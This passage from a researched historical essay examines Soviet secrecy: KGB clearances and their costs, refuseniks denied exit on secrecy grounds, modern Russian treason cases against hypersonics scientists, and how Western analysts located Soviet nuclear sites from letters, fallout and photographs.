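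The number of clearances is harder to defend. By the mid-1980s the KGB was carrying out up to 2.5 million checks a year. At one Vilnius research institute that made radio-measurement devices, 891 of the 1,997 employees had KGB-approved clearances in 1987, 644 of them on Form 3. In 1988 the KGB in the Ulyanovsk region reviewed its card index and found that 26 percent of the people in it had nothing to do with secret work. Another KGB review that year found that, among specialists with Forms 1 and 2 who travelled abroad, more than 70 percent never encountered a state secret. The figure was probably lower for cleared staff in general, because the KGB tried to keep people who knew secrets from leaving the country.

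The KGB had been trying to reduce the number of clearances since the late 1950s, but managers kept asking for more. Secret plants got priority for scarce supplies, so managers at other enterprises wanted to do business with them and needed clearances to visit. In 1988 the KGB largely stopped approving Form 3 clearances because it had concluded that its checks at that level were useless.

### The cost of keeping track of secret paper

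The British economic historian Mark Harrison has tried to measure what secrecy cost the Soviet state. His best-known result comes from *Secrecy and State Capacity* (2017), in which he sorted 1,003 of the Lithuanian KGB's management files from 1954 to 1982 by keywords in the archive's inventory. About 34 percent were inventories, receipts, transfer certificates, audit reports and similar records for keeping track of secret documents. Police work, the next largest group, accounted for 20 percent.

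The share was so large partly because the records of secret papers were secret too. An inventory of secret letters was itself secret, so somebody had to enter it in another inventory. Harrison (2013), in *Accounting for Secrets*, compares the effect to a turnover tax, which adds a little to the cost of every transaction.

Harrison acknowledges that the files in the archive may not represent everything the office produced, and that a third of the files need not mean a third of the working day. Registers are often quick to fill in. The KGB also handled far more secret paper than most organisations, so the figure would surely be lower for a civilian workplace such as a dairy. A missile bureau may have been closer to the KGB's figure, but nobody has done the same count for one. The estimate is good evidence that tracking paper was a major activity in one secret police office, but much weaker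 evidence about the Soviet state as a whole. Harrison puts the equivalent American burden in 2010 at roughly a tenth as much.

In an earlier version of the study, Harrison finds that most officials followed the rules most of the time, but that carelessness could spread through an office until someone higher up intervened. Lezina's figures for Ukraine fit this, with 762 violations found in 2,165 full inspections in 1986.

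Much larger estimates circulated in the last Soviet years. At a parliamentary committee meeting in August 1990, participants heard that unjustified secrecy cost the country 30 to 40 billion roubles a year, about as much as the state spent on education and health. Another estimate was 40 to 60 billion. Neither came with an explanation of how it was calculated.

### The labour camps that could not legally be named

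A decree of 9 June 1947 imposed severe penalties on officials who disclosed secrets through carelessness. The law already punished spies harshly, but the decree gave ordinary officials new reason to worry.

The effect was strangest in the labour camps, whose identity and location were state secrets. A camp had to order food, send its timber or coal by rail, and pay through an account at the State Bank. Doing any of this revealed the camp's existence to the supplier, the railway or the bank, so a commandant could not do it legally.

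Commandants complained in writing to their superiors, which ensured that the superiors would share the blame if anything went wrong. The superiors then set up consultations between ministries. Harrison finds from the correspondence that officials debated solutions for years and adopted none. Business slowed, but the camps kept working because people found temporary ways around the law and gradually became less afraid of it.

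The March 1948 manual on protecting state secrets, which put the decree into practice, covered both secret and top-secret papers but was itself top secret, so an official cleared only for secret papers could not read the rules for handling them. That August the finance ministry, which was preparing the national budget, asked the interior ministry to confirm how many prisoners and guards it had to pay for. The interior ministry refused because too many finance and bank employees would see the figures.

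Harrison thinks officials lost many thousands of hours to such problems. The letters make that easy to believe, but they cannot show how much less the camps produced as a result.

### Whom the checks kept out

In December 1972 the KGB in the Lithuanian town of Panevėžys sent Vilnius a list of 79 people who held senior posts despite compromising evidence in their files. Harrison and Zaksauskienė analysed the list in *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy*, a wider study of the KGB's role in the economy. Of the 128 pieces of evidence on the list, only three concerned the person's current conduct, such as going to church or meeting foreigners without permission. Most of the rest concerned the person's family or childhood, or what the person had done in the 1940s.

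Harrison argues that the KGB could not see whether people were loyal, so it relied on poor substitutes such as family background. It must have held back loyal citizens because of their relatives and let through disloyal ones whose families had clean records.

The argument is convincing, but three out of 128 probably understates how much present conduct mattered. The 79 people had kept their jobs, and others whose recent behaviour had offended the KGB may already have lost theirs. The same reports cover ten people to whom the KGB had refused clearance, and five of the 28 items against them concerned their own present conduct. Lithuania was also unusual because the Soviet Union had annexed it in 1940 and many families had a member who had fled abroad, fought the Soviet authorities or been deported.

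The KGB turned down about 7 percent of applicants in Lithuania in both 1973 and 1981. This leaves out people who never applied because they expected a refusal. But too few people had spotless records to fill every post, and in 1988 about 600 of the 12,000 people in Lithuania with Forms 1 and 2 had something compromising in their files.

It is uncertain whether the checks made Soviet institutes less competent. Harrison thinks they may have kept out unusually talented people, but that an economy built for mass production had little use for such people. This argument applies less to weapons design, which needed exceptional people. The state could make exceptions for a physicist it already knew it needed, as it did for Yuli Khariton at Arzamas-16, but a new graduate with a similar family background could not expect the same treatment.

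### The defence budget that nobody could add up

The Soviet Union's published budget listed 17.1 billion roubles for defence in 1980, less than 3 percent of national output. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated the spending at 48.7 billion, and the CIA at 94 billion.

After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, he needed a believable figure for Soviet military spending to use in arms control talks. In November 1986 the party leadership decided to publish the true figure, but officials then discovered that they did not have it. They knew what the armed forces paid for weapons, but those prices were far below what the weapons cost to make, and the subsidies that covered the difference were scattered through other accounts. Their total was so small that nobody would have believed it. One Central Committee secretary proposed inventing a more acceptable figure. In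 May 1989 Gorbachev announced 77.3 billion roubles, which Western specialists still considered too low.

Harrison reconstructs this from the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a senior defence industry official, and concludes that Soviet leaders had been "flying blind" for decades. Secrecy was only part of the reason, because planners set prices throughout the economy and even a published defence budget based on those prices would have been misleading. But critics could have pointed out the problem much earlier if the figures had been public. Some information was also withheld from people who needed it. Åslund (2023), reviewing Harrison's book, mentions Gorbachev's complaint that he could not see the real economic figures even as the party's second-ranking official.

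Defence plants also used secrecy against their own customer, the defence ministry. In the 1930s the law required plants to charge the ministry their costs plus a fixed margin, so the ministry needed to know those costs. Plant managers repeatedly refused to disclose them, saying they were military secrets.

### Computers reserved for weapons work

The Soviet state treated early computers mainly as military equipment, although they could have been useful to most branches of science and to economic planning. In January 1950 a secret decree started two rival projects to build a large digital computer. One was at an institute of the Academy of Sciences under Mikhail Lavrentyev, who later founded Akademgorodok. The other belonged to the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction, which later classified Maiorov's textbook.

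The Academy's institute and the ministry had little reason to share what they learned, because whichever finished its machine first could expect it to go into mass production. In 1955 an engineer at the institute complained that its staff knew more about foreign research than about the ministry's.

When the Academy asked in 1954 to announce its computer, the BESM, the ministry objected that the Academy had no right to declassify it, and the party sided with the ministry. Gerovitch thinks the ministry may have been using secrecy to protect its own project, though this is hard to prove. The Academy's deputy director of computing argued convincingly that the silence was pointless, writing that denying the existence of Soviet computers was almost like denying that the country had railways. Soviet delegates finally described the machines at a conference in West Germany in October 1955, before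 the Soviet press had mentioned them.

Few civilian scientists could use the computers. The Academy opened a supposedly civilian computing centre in 1955, and a commission recommended reserving at least a fifth of its time for unclassified work. But the commission's members were all leading defence scientists, and they mostly ignored their own recommendation. They also quarrelled over computer time. Mstislav Keldysh, whose mathematicians worked on missiles and nuclear weapons, complained that 140 hours in one month was far too little. The cosmonaut Georgy Grechko, who worked at the centre as a young engineer, recalled that Kurchatov's people had the computer by day and Korolev's by night, with perhaps five minutes left for the astronomers.

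At another institute, the engineers Mikhail Kartsev and Nikolai Matiukhin said in 1954 that they wanted wider uses for computers, and Matiukhin suggested economic planning. Both spent the rest of their careers building military machines. In the United States, where the armed forces had also paid for much of the early development, computers soon spread to business.

The shortage of computers was also an obstacle, and weapons designers would have had first use of them even without secrecy. According to a 1952 report, three large digital computers were under construction in the Soviet Union, while the United States had 11 in operation and ten more on the way. The Soviet press was also attacking cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which made it risky to propose computers for biology or social science. Specialists still had access to foreign ideas,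 since most Western technical books on computing appeared in Russian within two years.

Military interest at first helped Soviet computing. The first Soviet digital computer, built in Kiev by a team of fewer than thirty people, had received little support from the local academy's president, a biologist who saw little use for it. Funding came once the government decided that such machines mattered for defence. The secrecy rules later did harm by keeping textbooks from students and machines from people without clearances, who could have found other uses for computers.

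### Military threat or protection of the regime?

Harrison explains Soviet secrecy mainly by politics. The Bolsheviks kept the habits of an underground party after they took power, and secrecy then protected the dictatorship from scrutiny. The Russian economist Dmitry Fomin (2024) rejects this in *Миф о Левиафане*. He argues that the Soviet Union kept so many secrets because it spent most of its history preparing for war, fighting one or facing the threat of another.

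Fomin's main evidence is the timing. The Soviet government published many statistics in the 1920s, when former underground revolutionaries were still in charge. It began withholding them after 1931, as Japan invaded Manchuria and Soviet military spending rose. Statistical yearbooks returned in 1957, once the country had long-range bombers and was testing an intercontinental missile. Fomin also points out that Britain withdrew economic statistics from public view during the Second World War, and asks what political purpose a ban on panoramic photographs of cities could have served.

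This correction is useful because a democratic government would also have hidden much of the work described in these cases. But the 1920s do not disprove Harrison's argument. The party was already setting up secret departments and writing rules for secret papers then, and it took time to build a system that worked.

The later dates fit Fomin's theory less well. The list of state secrets grew from 17 sections to 146 between 1956 and 1980, mostly in the period that he considers more open. Secrecy about the military budget did not follow the threat of war either. The government published honest figures until 1929 and false ones from 1930, when it wanted to look good in disarmament talks. It decided to return to honest figures in 1935, when those talks had failed and war was more likely.

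One of Fomin's British examples supports Harrison. During the war, Churchill's government suppressed an American report that blamed poor coal production on hostility between miners and managers. Fomin says the real reason was fear that the report would encourage strikes. If so, the government was using secrecy to protect itself from its own workers, as Harrison says Soviet leaders did. Fomin does not challenge Harrison's estimates of what secrecy cost.

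Åslund criticises Harrison from the opposite direction, objecting that Harrison never demonstrates his claim that a small amount of secrecy makes a state more effective. The Nordic countries have had very open governments since the eighteenth century and are among the best run in the world. But they also keep military secrets, so their example is a better argument against secret budgets than against secret weapons laboratories.

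Despite their dispute, Harrison and Fomin would both expect a radar institute's drawings to be secret. Fomin's explanation can even cover some civilian factories, which might have had secret plans for wartime production. It is much harder to see how a foreign army could have used the number of building workers killed in accidents, but the ministry responsible had an obvious reason to hide it.

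## Travel bans and emigration refusals for people who knew secrets

Engineers could remember secrets even after a First Department collected their notebooks each evening, so the state also controlled who could leave the country. Soviet citizens needed official permission for any trip abroad, and no law gave them a right to travel abroad until May 1991. People denied permission to emigrate became known as refuseniks, and most were Jews who hoped to move to Israel.

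### How an application became a refusal

Would-be emigrants needed an invitation from a relative abroad and a reference from their workplace, so their employer learned of the plan at once. They submitted their papers to OVIR, the interior ministry's visa office. Under a 1970 KGB instruction described by Lezina, a KGB officer then checked the security and police files and advised the ministry whether to let the person leave. The procedure continued after the KGB was dissolved. In *Human Rights and State Secrecy*, Altshuler (1996) reports that security officers in the 1990s started their inquiries at the applicant's workplace and that their conclusion was decisive in most cases.

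OVIR often gave applicants only a vague reason for refusing them, according to *Who Were the Refuseniks?*. A refusal had no end date, and in the 1970s no commission heard appeals. Soviet officials sometimes said that a secret job could bar people from emigrating for at most ten years after they left it, but the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) reported in 1988 that the restriction often lasted much longer.

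Applicants had often lost their jobs by the time they were refused. Chemistry World (1987) describes institutes that dismissed scientists on the day they handed in their papers, and others that kept them waiting for months. Refuseniks could lose access to laboratories, computers and specialist libraries. Many lost their doctorates, and some could not publish at all. They still had to find work, because the police could prosecute unemployed people for "parasitism". Spector's *Refuseniks Celebrate New Triumphs, Face New Hurdles* reports that Yuri Magarshack, a physicist who had run a laboratory at Leningrad's Polytechnical Institute, had to support himself as a lifeguard during an eleven-year wait. Dismissal also cut people off from new secrets, so what they knew became more outdated with each year of refusal.

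An applicant's relatives could also lose their security clearances, and from 1987 the rules expressly denied clearance to anyone whose close relative had applied to move abroad.

### Conference trips

The Communist Party's travel commissions, which received the KGB's opinion, decided on official trips such as those to conferences. Scientists normally travelled in a delegation and had to assume that somebody in it would report to the KGB. The 1970 instruction required officers to find out what secrets candidates really knew, and to let fewer people with secrets leave. Candidates who wrote to foreigners or had often been abroad got extra attention, which could continue during the trip. Few people travelled at all. In the late 1980s, only about 2,000 of Lithuania's 3.6 million inhabitants visited capitalist or developing countries each year.

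Meetings with foreign colleagues inside the USSR were also restricted. From 1972, an institute had to get the KGB's agreement to any visit by foreigners at least five days ahead, and keep a list of staff approved to talk to the visitors.

Yet people who knew very important secrets could travel if the state trusted them. Igor Kurchatov went to Britain with Khrushchev in 1956 and lectured at its nuclear research centre. The state had some reason to let Kurchatov travel while forbidding a junior engineer to emigrate, because Kurchatov was almost certain to return and an emigrant would be permanently beyond the reach of Soviet law. But this reasoning applied only if the engineer knew something worth hiding.

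### Refusals without a secret

Officials gave Viktor Nekipelov, a pharmacist, poet and human rights activist, several different reasons for not letting him emigrate. *Right to Leave, September 1977-November 1978*, a report in the underground bulletin Chronicle of Current Events, records them. At first an official told him to prove that the man who had invited him was his twin brother, and added that his father opposed the move. In March 1978 the reason was his son's military service, which ended in May. On 31 July a colonel at OVIR told Nekipelov that the refusal was "on security grounds". He replied that he had never had access to state secrets and that the authorities knew this. Since officials had first raised unrelated objections, the security claim was probably a pretext.

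In March 1989 the refusenik Judith Lurie told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that officials had just issued new refusals to people whose last contact with secret work was 10, 15 or even 25 years earlier, and to several who had never had any. Outsiders could not check such accounts because the state would not reveal what it thought a person knew.

The state also wanted to keep the scientists it had paid to train, a motive unrelated to secrecy. On 10 June 1968 the KGB chief, Yuri Andropov, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wrote to the party leadership about Jewish emigration. The engineer Yuli Kosharovsky, a refusenik for 17 years, summarises their note in *The Struggle for Aliya and Survival as Refuseniks*, part of a history on the Wende Museum's website. They intended to release mainly elderly people without specialised education, along with some nationalists and "religious fanatics"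 whom they considered a bad influence.

The Soviet Union could not easily tell other countries that it was refusing emigration to keep its graduates. The UN covenant on civil and political rights, which it ratified in 1973, allows a state to restrict departure to protect national security but does not mention keeping graduates, so secrecy was the more respectable explanation.

### The refuseniks' seminars

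The physicist Alexander Voronel worried that scientists who had lost their laboratories would fall behind. His colleague Mark Azbel, quoted in the Wende Museum's *Seminars*, wrote that isolation could lead to "intellectual starvation". Some refuseniks disliked the idea of a seminar because they were fighting to leave the country. Voronel went ahead, and about twenty scientists met in his flat on Sundays to talk about their work. Sympathetic Western scientists sometimes joined them, the physicist John Ziman recalled in the London Review of Books. *Physicists for Human Rights in the Former Soviet Union* dates the seminar to 1973 and calls it the first openly independent scientific body in Soviet history.

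The police mostly harassed the seminar in small ways. The KGB once changed the lock on the flat while Voronel was out of town, and a militia captain ordered 18 scientists to leave, according to JTA's *Soviet Police Prevent Jewish Scientists from Holding Seminar*. The authorities reacted much more strongly in the summer of 1974, when the group invited foreign colleagues to an international seminar on using physics and mathematics in other fields. *Moscow's Unofficial Scientific Seminar, 1974*, also from the Chronicle, reports that the organisers had received more than thirty papers. The authorities kept the foreigners out and locked up Voronel, Azbel and others for about two weeks. Voronel got his visa at the end of that year, which fits the 1968 policy of letting troublesome people go.

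Alexander Lerner, a cybernetics specialist who had applied to leave in 1971, ran another seminar at home, on mathematics in biology and medicine. It lasted about ten years, until KGB officers came to his flat and banned it, as he recalled in JTA's *Esteemed Scientist Insists Every Jew Wants to Leave USSR*. Viktor Brailovsky, a later host of the Sunday Seminar, was in custody from 13 November 1980 on a charge of anti-Soviet slander. Police outside his flat turned away 40 participants, telling them there was a funeral and the area was being fumigated (JTA's *Moscow Seminar Barred Again*). Brailovsky and Lerner also organised seminars that moved from place to place.

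For most of the 1970s, Western scientists could spend a Sunday afternoon with people, some of whom supposedly knew too much to be allowed to emigrate. The KGB was probably listening, and anyone who discussed secret work risked a charge of treason. But officials would surely have stopped the visits much earlier if they had been seriously worried about a leak.

### Sakharov in Gorky

In 1975 the Soviet authorities refused to let Andrei Sakharov go to Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize, citing the important secrets he knew. He had been taken off weapons work seven years earlier, but the principles of a hydrogen bomb do not go out of date that quickly, so the refusal was defensible on security grounds.

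Sakharov's exile in 1980 is much harder to defend on grounds of secrecy. On 22 January, after he had criticised the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, police stopped his car in Moscow and the authorities flew him to Gorky, now Nizhny Novgorod, without a trial. Gorky was closed to foreigners because of its defence plants, so foreign journalists could not visit him, and a policeman sat outside his door. His wife, Elena Bonner, carried his statements to Moscow until 1984, when a court confined her to Gorky too.

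Andrei Sakharov had lived in Moscow for more than eleven years after losing his weapons work, and had often met foreign correspondents, before the government exiled him. This long delay suggests that the government did not exile him for fear he would reveal bomb designs. He had been giving the correspondents his opinions, and the exile kept those opinions from the outside world. Mikhail Gorbachev telephoned him in December 1986 to say he could return to Moscow. Two years later the government let him visit the United States.

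### The Jackson-Vanik amendment and the easing of the late 1980s

In August 1972 the Soviet government began to charge emigrants for their higher education. It soon dropped this tax under foreign pressure, but an exit visa and the compulsory loss of citizenship still cost 700 to 800 roubles a person, at least a month's salary for a highly skilled professional. Senator Henry Jackson and Congressman Charles Vanik had meanwhile proposed using trade to force a change, and the US Congress passed their amendment in December 1974. It denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration, unless the president granted a waiver.

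Emigration figures from the time do not show the historic turning point that Altshuler sees in the amendment. About 35,000 Jews left in 1973 and only 13,000 in 1975, after the Soviet Union had rejected the American terms. The number rose to 51,000 in 1979, then fell to 914 in 1986, with the same law in force throughout. Emigration seems to have depended more on general relations between the two governments, which worsened sharply after the invasion of Afghanistan. The amendment may have had more effect later, when Moscow badly wanted trade. Altshuler's best evidence dates from the 1990s, when Russia's prime minister was asking for an end to the sanctions and campaigners could use them to resist the security service.

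Under Gorbachev, emigration recovered to 8,155 in 1987 and 15,640 in the first eleven months of 1988. In early December 1988, days before Gorbachev was due in New York, officials told a large group of refuseniks that their supposed knowledge of secrets would no longer be grounds for refusing them. As many as 120 people may have benefited, though they still needed permission to leave. JTA's *12 Refuseniks Receive Permission* (1989) lists Alexander Pyatetsky of Kiev, whose family was already in the United States, so he apparently waited four more months.

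### How many people did secrecy hold back?

There seems to be no reliable total for the Soviet period. Refuseniks reported the figure of 120 after hearing it from an OVIR official, and it covered only people whose position was improving.

The best official figure is from February 1994, when the head of Russia's visa service told a government commission that about 6,000 people had received secrecy refusals. Only 180 of them had reapplied to emigrate, and the rest wanted to travel temporarily. The following year Leonid Paperno, who headed a council of refuseniks, estimated in The Christian Science Monitor's *Passport Denied* that the authorities were stopping fewer than 300 people from emigrating and as many as 8,000 from travelling. His estimates lend the official figure some support, but he worked closely with Altshuler and the commission, so he may have started from their number.

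Neither figure includes people who expected a refusal and never applied. The figures are also a poor guide to the 1970s, when far fewer people could apply for a private trip abroad. By 1997, a monitoring group knew of about 60 Russian Jews whom the authorities would not let emigrate on secrecy grounds, according to JTA's *Post-communist Russia Denies Some Jews Permission to Leave* (1997).

### Did the state need to keep these people?

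People who leave a country can take secrets with them, as the German missile engineers and Lev Tumerman did. Even an emigrant who understood only part of a weapon could be useful, because foreign intelligence officers could question many people about suppliers, colleagues and test dates and combine their answers. Some knowledge could also stay useful for decades, because a warhead can remain in service that long. Once someone had left, the state could not reverse a mistaken decision to let them go.

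All this is a good reason to hold some people back for some years, but it does not explain a wait of 17 years or a refusal to someone who had never done secret work. The state had released the German missile engineers by 1953, once it thought their knowledge was out of date. They were an easier case, but officials evidently understood long before the refuseniks applied that secret knowledge goes out of date.

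The December 1988 release is also hard to explain on security grounds. The people on the list had worked in different places and had waited from about ten to 17 years, so their secrets are unlikely to have become harmless in the same week. A general review could have ended just then, but Gorbachev's visit explains the timing more convincingly.

Refusals could reveal secrets. If officials told someone from an apparently civilian institute that he knew too much to leave, the institute probably did military work. The mathematician Natan Sharansky and other activists kept lists of refuseniks and their former workplaces, and in November 1976 Robert Toth of the *Los Angeles Times* used such information in an article about secret Soviet institutes. The prosecution's espionage case against Sharansky was based in part on information that OVIR's refusals had revealed. In 1978 a court sentenced him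 to 13 years for treason, and he left prison in an East-West exchange in 1986.

### The five-year rule

The Soviet law of May 1991, which took effect in Russia in January 1993, let citizens apply for a foreign passport without an invitation. The authorities could impose a five-year travel ban on someone who had known important secrets, and a longer one if the secrets were "of special importance".

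Russia also set up a commission to hear appeals. By October 1995 it had received about 450 and had ruled for the applicant in almost 90 percent of cases. This suggests that many refusals were poorly justified, but it is weak evidence about the five-year rule itself, because the commission rarely questioned the first five years and mostly struck down extensions. Its executive secretary recalled a woman who could not get a passport because she had once stamped "secret" on foreign journals, which any bookshop could by then sell. Applicants also had trouble preparing a case because the list of secrets was still secret.

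A 1996 law narrowed the grounds further. The state could restrict only people who had voluntarily signed a contract for secret work, and for no more than five years after their last access to secrets. The security service, by then called the FSB, won an exception that allowed another five years in special cases.

Today a commission usually decides on the ban when an employee leaves a secret job, and the employee must sign to confirm seeing the decision, according to the Galich district administration in Kostroma region. Former employees therefore know about the ban and its end date in advance, unlike Soviet refuseniks. But breaking the ban has been a crime since July 2022, punishable by up to three years in prison. Российская газета describes a woman from Yekaterinburg who left a defence plant in 2025 and could not go abroad until 2030. While on holiday in Sochi, she tried to join an excursion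 to Abkhazia, which Russians can enter without a foreign passport. Border guards stopped her, and a court fined her 25,000 roubles.

The rules now apply well beyond weapons plants. A decree of May 2024 requires people with access to secrets, including judges and members of parliament, to give at least 30 days' notice of foreign travel. The New Times' *Lawyers working on cases involving state secrets have been restricted from leaving* (2025) reports that lawyers who have read top-secret material in court cases can also lose the right to leave the country.

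### The hypersonics cases

Russia has also prosecuted scientists for foreign contacts that their own institutes had encouraged. T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026) counts 11 physicists charged with treason since 2015 in cases connected with hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). The first was Vladimir Lapygin, then 75, of TsNIIMash, the missile institute formerly called NII-88. Three have died. One of them, the laser physicist Dmitry Kolker, had advanced cancer when the FSB took him from a hospital bed in June 2022, and he died within days. His link to the other cases is uncertain, since T-invariant found no joint papers between him and the Novosibirsk institute at the centre of them.

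Courts have imprisoned three leading scientists from that institute, the Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics (ITAM). In 2024 Anatoly Maslov was sentenced to 14 years and the director, Alexander Shiplyuk, to 15. On 5 May 2026 Valery Zvegintsev, aged 82, and his co-author Vladislav Galkin, from a university in Tomsk, each received 12 and a half years. Both had pleaded not guilty. The case against them may have been based on an article on gas dynamics in an Iranian journal, according to Kommersant's *Медэкспертиза назначена осужденному за госизмену сибирскому физику* (2026). Trevelyan (2026) reports in *Two Russian hypersonic scientists get long jail terms at closed-door treason trial* that supporters maintain the security services had cleared the men's publications and conference trips in advance.

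Russia has reason to protect this research because it has used hypersonic missiles in Ukraine. The trials are closed, so outsiders cannot rule out that someone passed on a secret. But the confessions are weak evidence. Alexander Kuranov, a scientist from St Petersburg, testified against at least one colleague and got seven years, although the legal minimum for treason is 12. Another defendant, Anatoly Gubanov, admitted guilt, and his lawyer said investigators had put him under severe psychological pressure.

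In a 2023 open letter, ITAM's staff wrote that the state judged their work by how widely they published it, yet "any paper or presentation can lead to high treason charges". When young researchers from Akademgorodok asked the regional FSB where the limits were, the answer, according to T-invariant, amounted to "Just work well and don't do anything bad." One ITAM scientist knows three young colleagues who have left the institute since the arrests.

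The same scientist thinks that the KGB tried to prevent leaks, whereas the FSB gets credit for arrests. This is too kind to the KGB, given what happened to Sharansky. The criticism of the FSB is more plausible, if the security services really did clear the hypersonics researchers' work in advance.

Shiplyuk now works in a prison sewing shop in Syktyvkar, without access to scientific literature. He has repeatedly asked the authorities to let him use his training, and has suggested closed research centres similar to a *sharashka*. The authorities do not appear to have taken up the idea.

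The arrests have continued. On 24 June 2026 the authorities detained Maxim Kravchuk, a 35-year-old aerodynamics specialist at TsNIIMash, on a treason charge. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026) mentions trips he made to Ukraine and Moldova between 2016 and 2019, but the case is secret and it is not known whether the trips are related to the charge. Zvegintsev and Galkin were still under house arrest when their appeal opened on 29 October. The court adjourned so that doctors could examine Galkin, whose relatives say he is too ill to serve a prison sentence.

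## How Western intelligence found the secret sites, and what it missed

In 1955 the Soviet Union sent home most of the German scientists who had worked on its atomic project. American and British intelligence officers had been tracking them for ten years and were ready to question them. Using information from returning Germans, published articles, fallout, radio intercepts and aerial photographs, the United States found almost every large Soviet nuclear site by the mid-1960s, but it had much more trouble finding out what went on inside them.

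### German scientists and prisoners of war

About 400 scientists and technicians from Germany and Austria went to the Soviet Union for the atomic project. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, by Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA analyst who spent years on the subject, describes the effort to track them. Agents in East German institutes learned little. Intercepting the scientists' letters home worked better, even after Soviet authorities tightened censorship in 1947 and gave every letter the same return address, Post Box 1037P in Moscow.

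The censors let the scientists write about the weather in their letters, and in 1951 British analysts used this to look for a group of biophysicists. They compared the weather described in about a dozen letters with Soviet weather charts for the same days, and found that only one stretch of the Urals fitted them all. The writer of one letter had spent 10 December in a city with an underground railway, which had to be Moscow, and reached a large town on the 12th. The next evening he had travelled five hours by train and then two hours by bus. The analysts concluded from railway timetables that he had changed trains at Sverdlovsk and got off at Kyshtym. The group was in fact near Kyshtym, at Laboratory B on Lake Sungul.

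German prisoners of war, who began to return in 1948, had often worked as builders or assistants and knew only their own tasks. Several had heard of the uranium enrichment plant, but only by its nickname, "Kefirstadt", after the local soft drink.

The Soviet authorities took the German nuclear scientists off secret work in 1952, well before sending them home, as they did with the German missile engineers. Western interrogators still learned a great deal from them. Nikolaus Riehl, who had run uranium metal production at Elektrostal, near Moscow, defected when he learned that he could not keep his Stalin Prize money. Others identified Kefirstadt as the plant at Novouralsk. Their mathematics for enriching uranium looked oddly familiar to the Americans, who eventually found the same symbols in wartime papers by the spy Klaus Fuchs.

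The German scientists knew much less about what the Soviets had done with their work. CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) explains that all-Soviet teams worked on the same problems in parallel. These teams received the Germans' results but almost never shared their own, and the Germans learned little about the production plants.

In the same report, the CIA noted that the Sungul site seemed to be expanding and suggested that it was becoming a centre for research on radiation and health. The expansion was almost certainly the new weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70. The CIA misjudged its purpose, probably because the agency's witnesses had left before the weapons designers arrived.

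### The first Soviet test, and what fallout revealed

By the late 1940s, the Americans had good evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to make plutonium. The CIA obtained a bill of lading for three freight cars of calcium that a chemical plant in East Germany had sent to Post Box 3, Elektrostal. The specifications called for calcium pure enough to make uranium metal, and the plant had orders to produce 30 tonnes a month, enough for about 60 tonnes of uranium. Analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was at least trying to build a large reactor.

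Western intelligence did not know how close the Soviet Union was to building a bomb. American officials thought the most likely date was 1953, so the test of 29 August 1949 came almost four years earlier than they expected. The US Air Force, which had been watching for a test, detected it from radioactive debris in the air.

The historian Vince Houghton blames the way the United States organised its intelligence, according to a review in War on the Rocks. During the war, the government feared German science, so it let General Leslie Groves, who headed the American bomb project, run a centralised intelligence service within the project. That service judged the German project correctly. It was dissolved in January 1947, and the CIA took over its work.

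Reorganisation probably did some harm, but the Soviet project was also a harder target than the German one. Groves's officers could follow Allied armies into Germany and seize laboratories. The date of the first Soviet bomb depended on how much plutonium Ozersk was making, which even senior people at the plant did not know.

After 1949, fallout was the best source on the bombs themselves. American scientists compared it with debris from their own tests and worked out a bomb's materials, power and efficiency. According to Bukharin, they correctly described many of the main Soviet designs up to 1962. But they could not learn from fallout how many bombs of each type the Soviet Union had. In 1963 the two countries agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, and Soviet engineers gradually learned to stop gas escaping from underground tests. In a 1965 estimate, American analysts acknowledged that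 their account of Soviet weapons rested almost entirely on tests up to 1962.

### Estimating uranium enrichment from a magazine photograph

To estimate how many bombs the Soviet Union could build, analysts needed to know how much enriched uranium it was making. Soviet plants enriched it by gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly more easily, so its share rises a little at each barrier. The pumps need enormous amounts of electricity, and a plant's output is proportional to the power it uses, so analysts who could measure the power supply could estimate the output.

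Soviet censors treated electricity in the Urals as secret, and the CIA's only serious studies of the whole network were two German military reports from 1944. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's power supply and now worked for the CIA, showed Lowenhaupt a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of the Urals power system's control room in Sverdlovsk. A diagram of the network covered the wall, but someone had taped over the names and meters.

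In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt recounts how Reeves worked out what the diagram meant:

1. He recognised a hydroelectric station near Perm, because a Soviet trade journal had printed a plan of how its power lines were connected.
2. From published reports, he knew where two of its lines went, and he followed them across the diagram to a substation at Sverdlovsk and on to other stations.
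3. He guessed that certain dots were generators. Two stations on the diagram had eight dots and five, matching the number of generators that a British delegation had seen there in 1957.
4. One important line was missing, because the magazine had cropped the picture. A Soviet anniversary book gave its length as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from the power station and arrived at Novouralsk, not at Sverdlovsk, where the line was supposed to end.
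5. Photographs from American camera balloons that had drifted across the country showed the strips cut through the forest for the lines, which confirmed several of the routes.

Once Reeves knew the power lines and generators, he could calculate how much power reached each nuclear site. In April 1959 he estimated that the Novouralsk plant received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 percent. That was about half of what Oak Ridge, the main American enrichment site, was using. He estimated 150 megawatts for the plutonium works at Ozersk, give or take 30 percent. By his own count, he had used more than a hundred Soviet articles, as well as prisoners' reports and local photographs.

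That July an American spy plane photographed Novouralsk. Analysts who studied its substations concluded that Reeves's figure was about 10 percent too high, which would put the true supply at roughly 900 megawatts. Their figure was also an estimate, but it was based on independent evidence and was close to Reeves's.

In 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants, but estimating their uranium output was harder because it was very unsure how efficiently they used that power. Photographs showed that the enrichment plant near Tomsk was about a sixth the size of Oak Ridge's, but size could not settle the question, since a building with better barriers inside would have produced more without looking any different.

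### A film from "somewhere in Siberia"

Soviet officials sometimes made useful evidence public themselves. In September 1958, at a Geneva conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, they showed a film about a new nuclear power station "somewhere in Siberia". They would not say where it was and did not intend to hand over the film. Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia* describes how American reactor engineers went to the screenings, divided up what each should watch for, and photographed the screen.

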